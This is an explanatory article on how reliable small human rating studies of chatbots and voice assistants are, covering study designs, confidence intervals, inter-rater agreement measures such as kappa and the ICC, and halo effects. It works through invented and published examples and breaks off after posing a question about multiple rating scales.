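# How reliable are small human rating studies of dialogue systems?

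## What is a small rating study, and what is it asked to prove?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in writing or speech, such as a customer-service chatbot, a voice assistant or a general-purpose chatbot. Developers of a new system usually want to show that it beats an older one, and a common way to do this is to have people hold or read conversations with both systems and score them. This kind of evaluation is a *rating study*, and the people who give the scores are *raters*. Many published rating studies have only a handful of raters. Developers use the scores to make a *claim of improvement*, which is that the new system is better for conversations and people beyond those in the study.

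People rate conversations because software has had trouble doing it. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the older automatic measures compare a system's reply with a reference reply, but a dialogue allows many good replies and the test data typically contain only one. A newer option is the *model judge*, a language model that scores conversations in place of a person. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which model judges correlated with human scores better than the older measures did, though the correlations were still low to moderate and varied a lot between methods. Models have improved a great deal since then, but developers still generally validate automatic measures against human judgements.

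### The choices in a design

Two rating studies of the same pair of chatbots can differ widely, for example in whether the raters talk to the system or only read what it wrote. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, call the first kind interactive and the second static. Of the 20 papers on open-ended chat they surveyed, 16 used static evaluation and two used interactive. In the static evaluation they describe, the rater reads an excerpt from a conversation between two humans, with only the last line supplied by the system. A rater who sees one line per system can't tell whether the system repeats itself. Other studies avoid that problem by showing raters whole transcripts.

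Live conversation takes more time, but raters learn what the system is like to use. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) worked through an assigned task with a system, then reported whether the task had succeeded and how they felt about the exchange. The researchers threw out low-quality conversations and kept 86, 98 and 99 ratings for the three systems they compared.

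Someone who only reads a transcript has to imagine all this. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) includes both kinds of rating for the same dialogues. Participants rated their own conversation as soon as it ended, and three outsiders later rated it under instructions to judge as if they were the user. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of how well outsiders can do this, and the results made them doubt any protocol that relies on a single outside reader. Some transcripts contain no human, because the developers let two copies of a system talk to each other. Smith and colleagues are somewhat sceptical of this "self-chat" because no person steers the conversation, but they also note that it has worked reasonably well in experiments.

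Studies also differ in whether raters score each reply as it arrives or the whole conversation at the end. Scoring each reply shows where in a conversation a system goes wrong. An overall score can reflect faults that no single reply contains, such as a contradiction between the second reply and the fifth, but it depends on the rater's memory. When Smith and colleagues collected both kinds of score from the same raters, the scores for late replies were more closely related to the overall score than the scores for early ones, which may mean that raters had partly forgotten how the conversation began.

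Raters can also judge one system at a time, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, or compare two side by side and say which is better. *TurnGuide* (2025) used the second design. Each participant received 30 pairs of spoken dialogues, with audio and transcripts, in random order within each pair, and had to pick the one whose content was more meaningful and coherent. People are generally better at telling two things apart than at placing one thing on an absolute scale, which is an advantage of comparison, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of systems being tested.

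These choices can change how clearly a study separates two systems. Smith and colleagues tested five designs on closely related chatbots. One contest compared a chatbot that had received extra training on dialogue with a version that hadn't. When raters chose between the two systems' replies during a live conversation, they picked the version with extra training as more human-sounding 81 per cent of the time. When raters instead read two finished conversations and answered nearly the same question, they picked it 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. But no design was best in every contest. When the contest was between a large and a small version of the same chatbot, whole-conversation scores separated the systems slightly better than live, reply-by-reply comparison did.

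The last choice is what to ask. A study can ask one overall question or ask about several qualities, such as fluency or relevance. Finch and Choi found 21 names for qualities in the 20 papers they reviewed, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Many names referred to the same quality, such as "readability" and "grammaticality", so they reduced the list to eight. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 122 studies and also found single names that covered several things. They borrow three terms from psychology. A *construct* is the idea a researcher cares about, such as user satisfaction. An *operationalisation* is a definition that makes the idea measurable, such as whether the system met the user's expectations. The *measure* is the questionnaire itself. Nobody can observe "quality" directly, so two papers that both report it may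 have measured different things.

### A recent example

In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) built a speech system that can listen and talk at the same time and follows instructions about its voice, the topic and how often it should interrupt. They used a model judge to score whether conversations from all their systems stuck to the short story, or narrative, in the instructions. They then ran a rating study to check whether the judge's scores were reliable.

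The study used 80 dialogues in three versions each, one from the original data set and one from each of the study's two best models, for a total of 240 items. Twelve raters each scored 20 dialogues in all three versions, or 60 items. Each item received three ratings, for a total of 720. The scale ran from 1 (unrelated to the narrative) to 5 (a perfect fit). The original dialogues averaged 4.17, and the two models averaged 3.00 and 2.68. The model judge gave all three lower scores but ranked them in the same order.

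In this study, raters judged finished dialogues, one whole dialogue at a time, on a single narrow quality. The models' dialogues were self-chat. All 12 raters were computer science researchers in Europe, and each needed about 56 minutes, which Züfle and colleagues cite as a reason for wanting automatic measures. The study seems well suited to its purpose. It would be weak evidence that people enjoy talking to one of these models more than the other, but Züfle and colleagues did not use it for that.

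### Small in which sense?

Is a study with 720 ratings small? That depends on what one counts, because a rating study has at least three sizes.

| Study | Raters | Conversations | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mem-PAL* | 2 | 80 pairs | 160 comparisons per question |
| Züfle and colleagues | 12 | 240 | 720 |
| *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* | 109 | 467 | 20,962 |

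In *Mem-PAL* (2025), a paper on assistants that remember their users, two students compared pairs of dialogues to check a model judge. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) describes a much larger collection of ratings, in which paid raters judged single replies on qualities such as relevance and whole dialogues on qualities such as efficiency. The collection is so large partly because each dialogue received many separate judgements.

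Of the three sizes, the number of ratings makes a study look largest, because it grows by multiplication. If the same 12 people had scored twice as many dialogues, Züfle and colleagues would have had 1,440 ratings but known no more about how a thirteenth person might score. Similarly, having more people rate the same dialogues adds no information about dialogues outside the set. There is no official threshold, but "small" here means roughly a dozen raters or fewer and at most a few hundred conversations, regardless of the number of ratings.

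### An invented study and its numbers

In a made-up example, a developer collects 50 conversations with each of two chatbots, A (the old one) and B (the new one). The same three raters score all 100 conversations from 1 to 5, which gives 300 ratings, 150 for each chatbot. Chatbot A averages 3.75 and chatbot B averages 4.00, and the developer announces that B is better.

Each of those averages is a *mean*, the sum of the ratings divided by the number of ratings. The *standard deviation* describes how widely single ratings scatter around their mean. In the invented study it is 1, so scores of 3 and 5 are ordinary for chatbot B. The gap between the chatbots' means is 0.25, a quarter of the standard deviation.

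The *standard error* describes the scatter of something else, namely the mean itself, if one ran the whole study again and again with fresh samples. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, illustrates it with blood sugar measurements from 36 people, whose standard deviation is 30. Across 10,000 imaginary repeats of that study, the means had a standard deviation of 5.01. Luckily nobody has to repeat anything, because a formula gives nearly the same answer from one sample:

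standard error = standard deviation / √(number of measurements)

The standard error here is 30/√36, or 5. For each chatbot in the invented study, it is 1/√150, or about 0.08. The difference between two means is less certain than either mean alone, and its standard error is √(1/150 + 1/150), or about 0.12.

A *95 per cent confidence interval* runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If many researchers built intervals this way, and their assumptions held, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. For the gap of 0.25 points, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.48, so the data are consistent with B being anywhere from barely better than A to nearly half a point better.

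The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data if A and B are equally good. In the invented study it is about 0.03. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is below 0.05, so the developer can report a significant improvement. The developer can't conclude that there is only a 3 per cent chance that the chatbots are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are. This mistake is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it, along with several related errors, among students, researchers and even teachers of statistics.

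P-values have a further limitation that matters more for rating studies. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including unstated ones. A small p-value can mean that the chatbots differ or that some other assumption is false. The figures of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.03 all assume that the 150 ratings of each chatbot are independent, but those ratings came from 50 conversations and three people. The following sections test the invented study on this point and others.

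### From scores to improvement

Even if the arithmetic is correct, the developer needs further inferences to get from "B scored 4.00" to "B is better". Educational testing has a well-developed account of these inferences, because examiners also have to infer from a few marks how somebody will perform in a job. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the account of the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treats the use of a score as a chain of inferences, each of which can fail by itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply his approach to machine learning and summarize it by saying that a measurement, together with stated assumptions, implies a conclusion. Without the assumptions, the measurement implies very little. Three inferences matter most for a rating study.

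When a rater gives a conversation a 4, the number should reflect something about that conversation. It won't if the rater skimmed the transcript, misread the question or gives almost everything a 4. Kane calls the inference from a rating to the conversation "scoring". The evidence for it is how the researchers worded the question, what answers they allowed, and how they chose and trained the raters.

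*From these conversations and raters to others.* The developer wants to know what next month's users will think of the system, but has only three raters' opinions of 100 conversations. Kane calls this step generalisation. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), the US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction for AI tests in general, between a system's accuracy on the test questions and its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that the two can differ meaningfully. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that are sufficient for generalising from a test: the test material is independent of the system under test, the items are drawn independently from the same population, and there are enough of them. A rating study has to meet such conditions for both its conversations and its raters, since it samples both. Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values apply to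 this step but not to the other two.

Even if any group of raters would prefer B in any set of conversations, B might not serve its users better. Raters may reward long or flattering answers that turn out to be useless. They may also be unlike real users, or rate in an unrealistic situation. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, paid workers played an assigned character for six messages, rather than seeking help with a problem of their own. Kane calls the step from ratings to real quality extrapolation. It depends on *validity*, which is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Adding raters makes the score more precise but doesn't improve its validity.

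The order of the steps matters too. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) points out that if an early assumption lacks support, the argument fails however good the evidence for the later ones. Kane adds one more inference after these, from the result to a decision, such as replacing A with B. Cook and Hatala illustrate this last step with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it often raises false alarms and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome.

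## How closely do raters agree, and how much agreement is enough?

If one rater gives a conversation a 2 and another gives it a 4, one of them may have misread it, or they may want different things from a chatbot. A single disagreement isn't enough to tell which. But the pattern of agreement across a whole study is good evidence of how much the scores depend on the conversations rather than on who rated them.

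### Matches and luck

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same score. Its weakness is that it counts matches that happen by chance. Two raters who tossed coins to choose between "good" and "bad" would agree on about half the items.

*Cohen's kappa* allows for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

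kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. If two raters each call half the conversations good and half bad, they will agree by chance on "good" 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time and on "bad" another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5.

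In two made-up examples, a pair of raters sorts 100 conversations into good and bad:

| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "good" | 40 | 88 |
| Both say "bad" | 40 | 2 |
| They disagree (half each way) | 20 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.23 |

In the lopsided example, each rater calls 93 of the 100 conversations good, so they would agree by chance on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 87 per cent. They actually agree on 90 per cent, which is only slightly better, so kappa is 0.23. This low figure reflects a real problem. Of the 12 conversations that at least one rater called bad, both raters called only two bad. A developer who wanted to know when the chatbot fails would learn little from their ratings.

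Lopsided categories are a practical problem because most replies from current systems are acceptable. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked raters whether a reply reasonably continued a conversation. Every model scored well above 80 per cent, and only replies picked at random did worse. The researchers decided to use this question mainly as a sanity check.

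### Scores on a scale

Basic kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* can give near misses less weight:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each person rates only some of the conversations.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) interprets an ICC of 1 to mean that it makes no difference who does the grading, and an ICC of 0 to mean that the score depends entirely on the grader.

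Alpha and the ICC are closely related. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a software package for the coefficient, explains that alpha is an intraclass correlation if disagreement is measured by squared distance and the scores fit a simple statistical model. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten versions of the ICC, which differ, for example, in whether the figure describes one rater or an average of several. Readers can't properly interpret "an ICC of 0.8" unless they know which version it is.

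### Agreement and reliability

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) separates *agreement* from *reliability*, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Agreement is the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability is how well the scores distinguish between the things rated, and researchers calculate it as a share of variance, as in the ICC.

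Ratings can have high agreement but low reliability, or the reverse. If 100 conversations are all about equally good and the raters give almost every one a 4, agreement is high but reliability is close to zero, because there are no real differences in quality for the scores to reflect. If one rater always scores a point below another, their percentage agreement is zero, even though they rank the conversations in the same order.

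In the invented study of chatbots A and B, let the variance of single ratings have these parts:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between conversations | 0.20 |
| Leniency (some raters score everything higher) | 0.20 |
| Rater-by-system (some raters favour A, others B) | 0.05 |
| Residual (everything else) | 0.55 |

The parts add up to 1, the square of the study's standard deviation. The residual includes both lapses of attention and a rater's considered preference for a particular conversation. *Single-rating reliability*, the reliability of one score from one rater, is 0.20/1.00, or 0.20. So four fifths of the variance in single scores is unrelated to which conversations are better.

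Leniency need not count as error in the invented study, because the same three people scored every conversation. A strict rater lowers the scores of A and B alike, which doesn't affect the comparison. Without leniency, the figure becomes 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this version "consistency" and the stricter one "absolute agreement", and recommend reporting both when raters differ in leniency. If different people had rated the two chatbots, the developer would have to use absolute agreement, because B's win might have come from having more lenient raters.

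Reliability also depends on which conversations are in the study. Suppose the developer adds conversations with a badly broken chatbot, which raises the variance between conversations from 0.20 to 0.80 and changes nothing else. Single-rating reliability rises to 0.80/1.60, or 0.50, although the raters are no better than before. For this reason, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* excludes two deliberately easy answer sheets from its agreement figures.

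### The reliability of an average

Developers seldom rely on one person's score for a conversation. They average several, and some of the raters' quirks cancel out. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of k raters, where r is single-rating reliability:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.20, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, and the average of twelve has a reliability of 2.4/3.2, or 0.75. The gains then slow down, and it takes 16 raters to reach 0.80 and 36 to reach 0.90. The formula assumes that the extra raters are like the existing ones and that their errors are independent, and averaging does not remove a bias that all of them share.

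Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that many papers in language processing use averaged ratings but report only the reliability of individual ones, which makes the data look less reliable than they are. Reporting only the reliability of the average can mislead readers just as easily. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes a collection of emotional speech recordings, gives an ICC of 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of the same ratings. A reader who saw only the 0.99 might think that one listener is enough.

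Unreliable scores also weaken the relationships that a study can observe. Statisticians call this *attenuation*, and two formulas describe it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √reliability

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. In the invented study, even a model judge that measured the true quality of conversations perfectly, with a reliability of 1, would produce scores that correlate with a single rater's at only √0.20, or about 0.45. The correlation would be about 0.65 with the average of three raters and about 0.87 with the average of twelve. A researcher who didn't know this might reject a perfect judge because its scores correlated weakly with one rater's.

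A standardised difference is the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation. For single ratings in the invented study, it is 0.25. If the scores varied only because of real differences between conversations, their standard deviation would be √0.20, or about 0.45, and the same 0.25-point gap would be 0.56 standard deviations. Noise in the ratings doesn't shrink the gap on average, but it adds scatter, so the developer needs more data to detect the gap.

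### A large test with outside raters

The invented study's single-rating reliability of 0.20 is close to what Müller and colleagues found. They recruited 124 online workers to rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Each worker read nine of these, chosen at random, and one dialogue of known low quality, included to catch people who weren't reading. The workers imagined themselves as the person seeking a recommendation and rated 18 qualities from 1 to 5, including accuracy, trust and rapport.

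The researchers removed seven workers who failed the checks or finished implausibly fast. The other 117 supplied 1,053 evaluations, between four and eight per dialogue. To estimate reliability, the researchers fitted a model that separates differences between dialogues from differences in leniency and from the residual. The table gives some of their results, with a last column calculated from the Spearman-Brown formula:

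| Quality | One rater | Average of about five | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 | 9 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 | 11 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

Accuracy and satisfaction had the highest single-rating reliability of the 18 qualities, and humanness had the lowest. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the 18 results aren't independent. Still, the evidence is convincing that one outside reader's score is mostly noise, even for accuracy and satisfaction, because the sample was large and the checks had already removed the most careless workers.

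The figure for humanness may be very low because both speakers in these dialogues were human, which would leave little real variation to detect. Low variation between items lowers reliability however good the raters are. Outside raters might be more reliable when judging a set of chatbots, some of which sound much more human than others.

### The puzzling zeros

Müller and colleagues also report a simpler "one-way" ICC, which treats all variation except differences between dialogues as error, including differences in workers' leniency. It was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities and 0.22 for the other, transparency. They attribute these results to some workers being so much stricter than others that the differences between dialogues were hidden.

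This explanation doesn't fit the design. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, describe the one-way model as suitable when a different group of raters scores each item, which is roughly what happened here. If workers get their dialogues at random, differences in their leniency add to the noise, and the one-way ICC should be close to the dialogues' share of the total variance. The single-rating figures in the table already measure that share, with leniency included in the total, so the one-way ICC for accuracy should be about 0.30.

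Leniency lowers the one-way ICC further if the same few raters score every item. Even then, a formula from Liljequist and colleagues implies that the coefficient for accuracy could not fall below about 0.19 with five raters. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because Müller and colleagues planned the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an ICC as low as 0.06.

Müller and colleagues report values of Krippendorff's alpha from 0.14 to 0.28, which also conflict with the one-way ICCs of zero. They treat alpha as a measure of ranking that discounts leniency, but *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) shows that the squared-distance version of alpha estimates the one-way ICC. Müller and colleagues used a version for ordered categories, so the two need not match exactly, but it's hard to see how accuracy could have an alpha of 0.28 and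 a one-way ICC of zero.

The most likely explanation is that the software that fitted the one-way model settled on a variance of zero for 17 qualities when a better answer existed. This is an inference from the published figures, and refitting the model to the raw ratings would test it. If it is right, the single-rating figures are still valid, but the claim that differences between dialogues become visible only when the analysis allows for leniency would no longer be supported.

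### Comparing figures from different studies

Two other results from 2026 differ widely. For a data set called UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues had five raters judge whether each proposed reply was reasonable and how its content and style compared with a professional scriptwriter's reply. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33, and all five raters gave the same score on about a quarter of the items. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100 and found an ICC of 0.996.

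Unanimous agreement on a quarter of items is better than it sounds, because unanimity among five people is a hard test. If each rater independently gave the most common score 76 per cent of the time, all five would do so on only 25 per cent of items. Kappa measures agreement between individual raters, and its basic form gives no credit for near misses, whereas the 0.996 describes the average of nine people's scores, on a scale where 71 counts as very close to 73.

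| Study | What people rated | Coefficient | One rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Whole dialogues | ICC | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.41 to 0.69 (about five raters) |
| Subasic and colleagues | Single replies | Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | – |
| Tiwari | Single answers | ICC | about 0.965 | 0.996 (nine raters) |

The 0.965 comes from running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards, and it is close to the average correlation of 0.967 that Tiwari reports between pairs of raters. So averaging explains very little of the gap between the studies. The material may explain more. Tiwari's answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and covered subjects such as mathematics and factual knowledge. Raters can easily score a set consistently when it mixes correct answers with obvious nonsense. Subasic and colleagues saw the same effect in their data, where raters agreed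 most about random replies and reworded versions of the human reply.

Even so, pairs of Tiwari's raters correlated at between 0.939 and 0.990, which is very close for judgements of written answers. The exercise would be worth repeating with new raters. Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the judgements, for instance because all the raters saw the same example score beforehand.

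### The customary cut-offs

Researchers often compare their coefficient with a published scale, but there are several scales and they conflict. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, reproduce two of them. Krippendorff advised discarding data below 0.67 and drawing only tentative conclusions below 0.80. Landis and Koch called anything above 0.2 "fair", above 0.4 "moderate" and above 0.6 "substantial". UPHELD's kappa of 0.33 is therefore fair on Landis and Koch's scale, but low enough on Krippendorff's to discard the data. Subasic and colleagues themselves call it moderate.

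The label given to an ICC also depends on the scale used. Müller and colleagues use a scale from Koo and Li, on which values below 0.50 are poor and values from 0.50 to 0.75 are moderate. Their average ICC is therefore poor for humanness (0.41) and moderate for accuracy (0.69). *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of scans after heel surgery, uses a scale from Cicchetti on which humanness would be fair and accuracy good. The *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* paper uses Cicchetti's boundaries but credits them to Koo and Li.

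The coefficient itself is also uncertain. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cites advice that an ICC needs at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. The invented study meets both conditions, but it has only the minimum three raters, so adding a fourth could greatly change its estimate of how much people differ in leniency.

How much reliability is enough depends on what the scores are for. If a researcher treats each conversation's score as the truth, perhaps to train or test a model judge, each score has to be reliable. An average of three raters with a reliability of 0.43 is a bad basis for that. If a developer only wants to compare two chatbots, much of the noise cancels out over 50 conversations per chatbot, so a study with modest reliability and many conversations can be more informative than one with very high reliability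 and only ten conversations.

A high coefficient doesn't guarantee a sound comparison either. In the invented study, rater-by-system variation, which comes from each rater's consistent preference for A or B, is only 0.05 of the total. Removing it would raise single-rating reliability only from 0.20 to 0.21, which would make no difference to whether the study met a cut-off. But collecting more conversations from the same three raters won't cancel their preferences, so this variation can matter more to a claim of improvement than the large residual does.

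### Is agreement overrated?

Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. Only 24 reported any measure of agreement, and nine of those used a measure that didn't suit the data. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.40 in the papers that reported it. By Krippendorff's standard, most of the evaluations should have been discarded.

The researchers doubt the standard for agreement more than the evaluations. They argue that two people can hold different and equally valid opinions on whether a text is fluent or useful, because people differ in how they read and use language. Demanding identical scores treats this variety as error. They propose also reporting a correlation, which shows whether raters follow the same pattern even when their scores differ.

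Their best example is 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but allows more than two raters, was 0.52, below Krippendorff's threshold. But the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second. So they differed mostly in how leniently they scored, and largely agreed on which descriptions were better.

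However, the correlation Amidei and colleagues chose, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, can overstate agreement. Gamma leaves out every pair of items to which either rater gave equal scores, and such pairs are common on a short scale. Suppose one rater approves nine of ten texts, and another approves only five, with the first rater's one rejection among the five she rejects. Gamma is a perfect 1, while kappa is 0.20. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to run higher than other correlations, and one of their three examples has only ten items, some with yes-or-no answers. In that example, three native English speakers had a perfect correlation for fluency, which is weak evidence that they shared a standard.

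Like a consistency ICC, a correlation is unaffected by differences in leniency between raters, so it is reasonable to use only when the same people rate both systems.

Raters can legitimately differ in taste as well as leniency. If some users like chatty answers and others can't stand them, raters will rank the conversations differently, and correlations will be low as well. Three raters' scores would then reflect their own preferences but be a poor guide to everybody else's. The remedy is to recruit more raters who resemble the users. Training the three to agree would raise every coefficient, but the scores might then measure how well the raters follow the training.

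## Do raters tell different qualities apart?

A rater who enjoyed a conversation may give it high marks for fluency, relevance, empathy and trust without thinking much about any of them. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, the tendency of a general impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. If the effect is strong, a developer can't tell which qualities improved, and higher scores on all four scales may be little stronger as evidence of a better system than a higher score on one.

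### Thorndike's officers

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, using ratings of military officers. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on choosing staff, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 on average with ability as a pilot. Intelligent cadets may well make somewhat better leaders, but it is hard to believe that intelligence is almost as closely related to physique.

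A later experiment showed that a general impression can change ratings of specific qualities. Students watched an interview in which the same instructor behaved either warmly or coldly, and those who saw the cold version were more likely to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They mistakenly believed that these features had made them dislike him, and that their dislike had not affected how they judged the features. So raters' own reports are weak evidence that they kept the qualities separate.

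### Halo or a real connection?

A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often go together. A chatbot that misunderstands a question will probably give an irrelevant and unhelpful answer, and a careful rater should mark it down for both. Psychologists call the real connection between qualities *true halo* and any extra correlation that raters add *halo error*.

Researchers have had great trouble separating halo error from true halo, the real correlation between the qualities being rated. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from the 1970s and found that researchers defined and measured rating errors inconsistently. A year later, William Cooper's review set out the standard account, in which the rater's overall impression strongly influences the specific scores. Murphy and colleagues (1993), in *Nature and consequences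 of halo error*, disputed nearly every part of the traditional view, including the beliefs that halo error is common, inflates correlations and does harm. They asked applied researchers to stop using measures of halo until someone could separate true halo from error.

In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlation between qualities varied widely. The correlations between their ratings changed only a little, and only extreme differences between the tapes produced a reliable change. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, discuss several studies in which ratings were less correlated than the true qualities. Noise in the ratings may explain some of those results, because it weakens correlations. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo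 error in performance ratings*, found that true halo, the real correlation between qualities, was unrelated to halo error, the raters' distortion of that correlation.

The correlations in an ordinary rating study therefore can't show how much halo error it contains. A developer could measure it with an experiment, for example by adding spelling mistakes to half the transcripts, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the empathy scores fall.

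### What dialogue ratings show

*FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) analysed the FED data set, in which five judges scored each conversation for ten specific qualities and for overall quality. Every pair of qualities was positively correlated, with values from 0.38 to 0.88. Coherence correlated with understanding at 0.83, and topic depth with informativeness at 0.84. The researchers sorted the ten specific qualities into six groups. Only consistency, inquisitiveness and recovery from errors were placed in groups of their own, because none of their correlations with other qualities reached 0.75.

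People's ratings of different qualities in computer-generated text can be less correlated than this. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), which covers six tasks, such as summarising documents and describing images, most pairs of qualities correlated at 0.5 or less. The highest correlation, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue reply was, which is unsurprising because the two questions are so similar.

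Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern in their large test with outside raters. Thirteen of their 18 qualities fell into three clusters:

- satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase
- user control, adaptability and attentiveness
- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

Each of the other five (humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability) was separate from the rest. Müller and colleagues conclude that raters formed one general impression of quality and that social qualities remained distinct from it.

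There are reasons to be cautious about both conclusions. The transcripts came from conversations between two humans, so questions designed for chatbots may have made little sense to the raters. Each dialogue also had its own mix of about five raters, so a dialogue with lenient raters would score higher on everything, even if each rater distinguished the qualities perfectly. And some of the qualities may really be connected, since a person who understands what film somebody wants will probably recommend a better one.

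The five separate qualities are the five with the lowest reliability in the study, although novelty ties with two others. Average reliability was 0.41 for humanness and 0.69 for satisfaction. If their noise were independent, a perfect true correlation between the two would appear as only √(0.41 × 0.69), or 0.53. So humanness may look distinct partly because the raters didn't rate it reliably. The same doubt applies to consistency in the FED data, where agreement between judges was 0.56, compared with more than 0.75 for every other quality.

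### Why whole systems look alike on every scale

Correlations between rating scales depend heavily on whether researchers first average the scores for each system. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each hold one conversation of up to ten minutes with one of seven voice assistants. Each person then gave scores from 1 to 6 for overall satisfaction, understanding, naturalness, response quality and effectiveness at the task. Across the 776 conversations, the correlations between scales ranged from 0.52 to 0.79. When the researchers first averaged each assistant's scores on each scale, the correlations across the seven assistants ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

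Gan and colleagues attribute the higher correlations to the small number of assistants and to averaging. Averaging is the better explanation, because having few assistants makes a correlation uncertain but doesn't generally make it higher. A single score depends on the assistant, the person, the task and how the conversation went. Averaging over about 111 conversations per assistant removes most of the variation that doesn't come from the assistant. The differences between assistants remain, and the stronger assistants tended to score higher on every quality.

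A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 15 per cent of the variance on each scale comes from differences between assistants, which is about what the published means and standard errors imply for overall satisfaction. Let these differences correlate perfectly between two scales, and let the remaining 85 per cent correlate at only 0.5. Then:

correlation across conversations = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.58

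correlation across averages = (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5/111) / (0.15 + 0.85/111) = 0.98

Raters can distinguish the qualities fairly well even when the system averages have a correlation of 0.98. The written comments suggest that these participants did. One wrote that the assistant understood the questions and answered them well but sounded as if it were reading from a book. Robotic speech was the most common complaint, appearing in 43 per cent of the 621 comments that expressed some dissatisfaction.

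### Six scales, little more than one result

Suppose the developer of chatbots A and B had used six scales, and B had scored higher on all of them. How much would that strengthen the claim that B is better than A?

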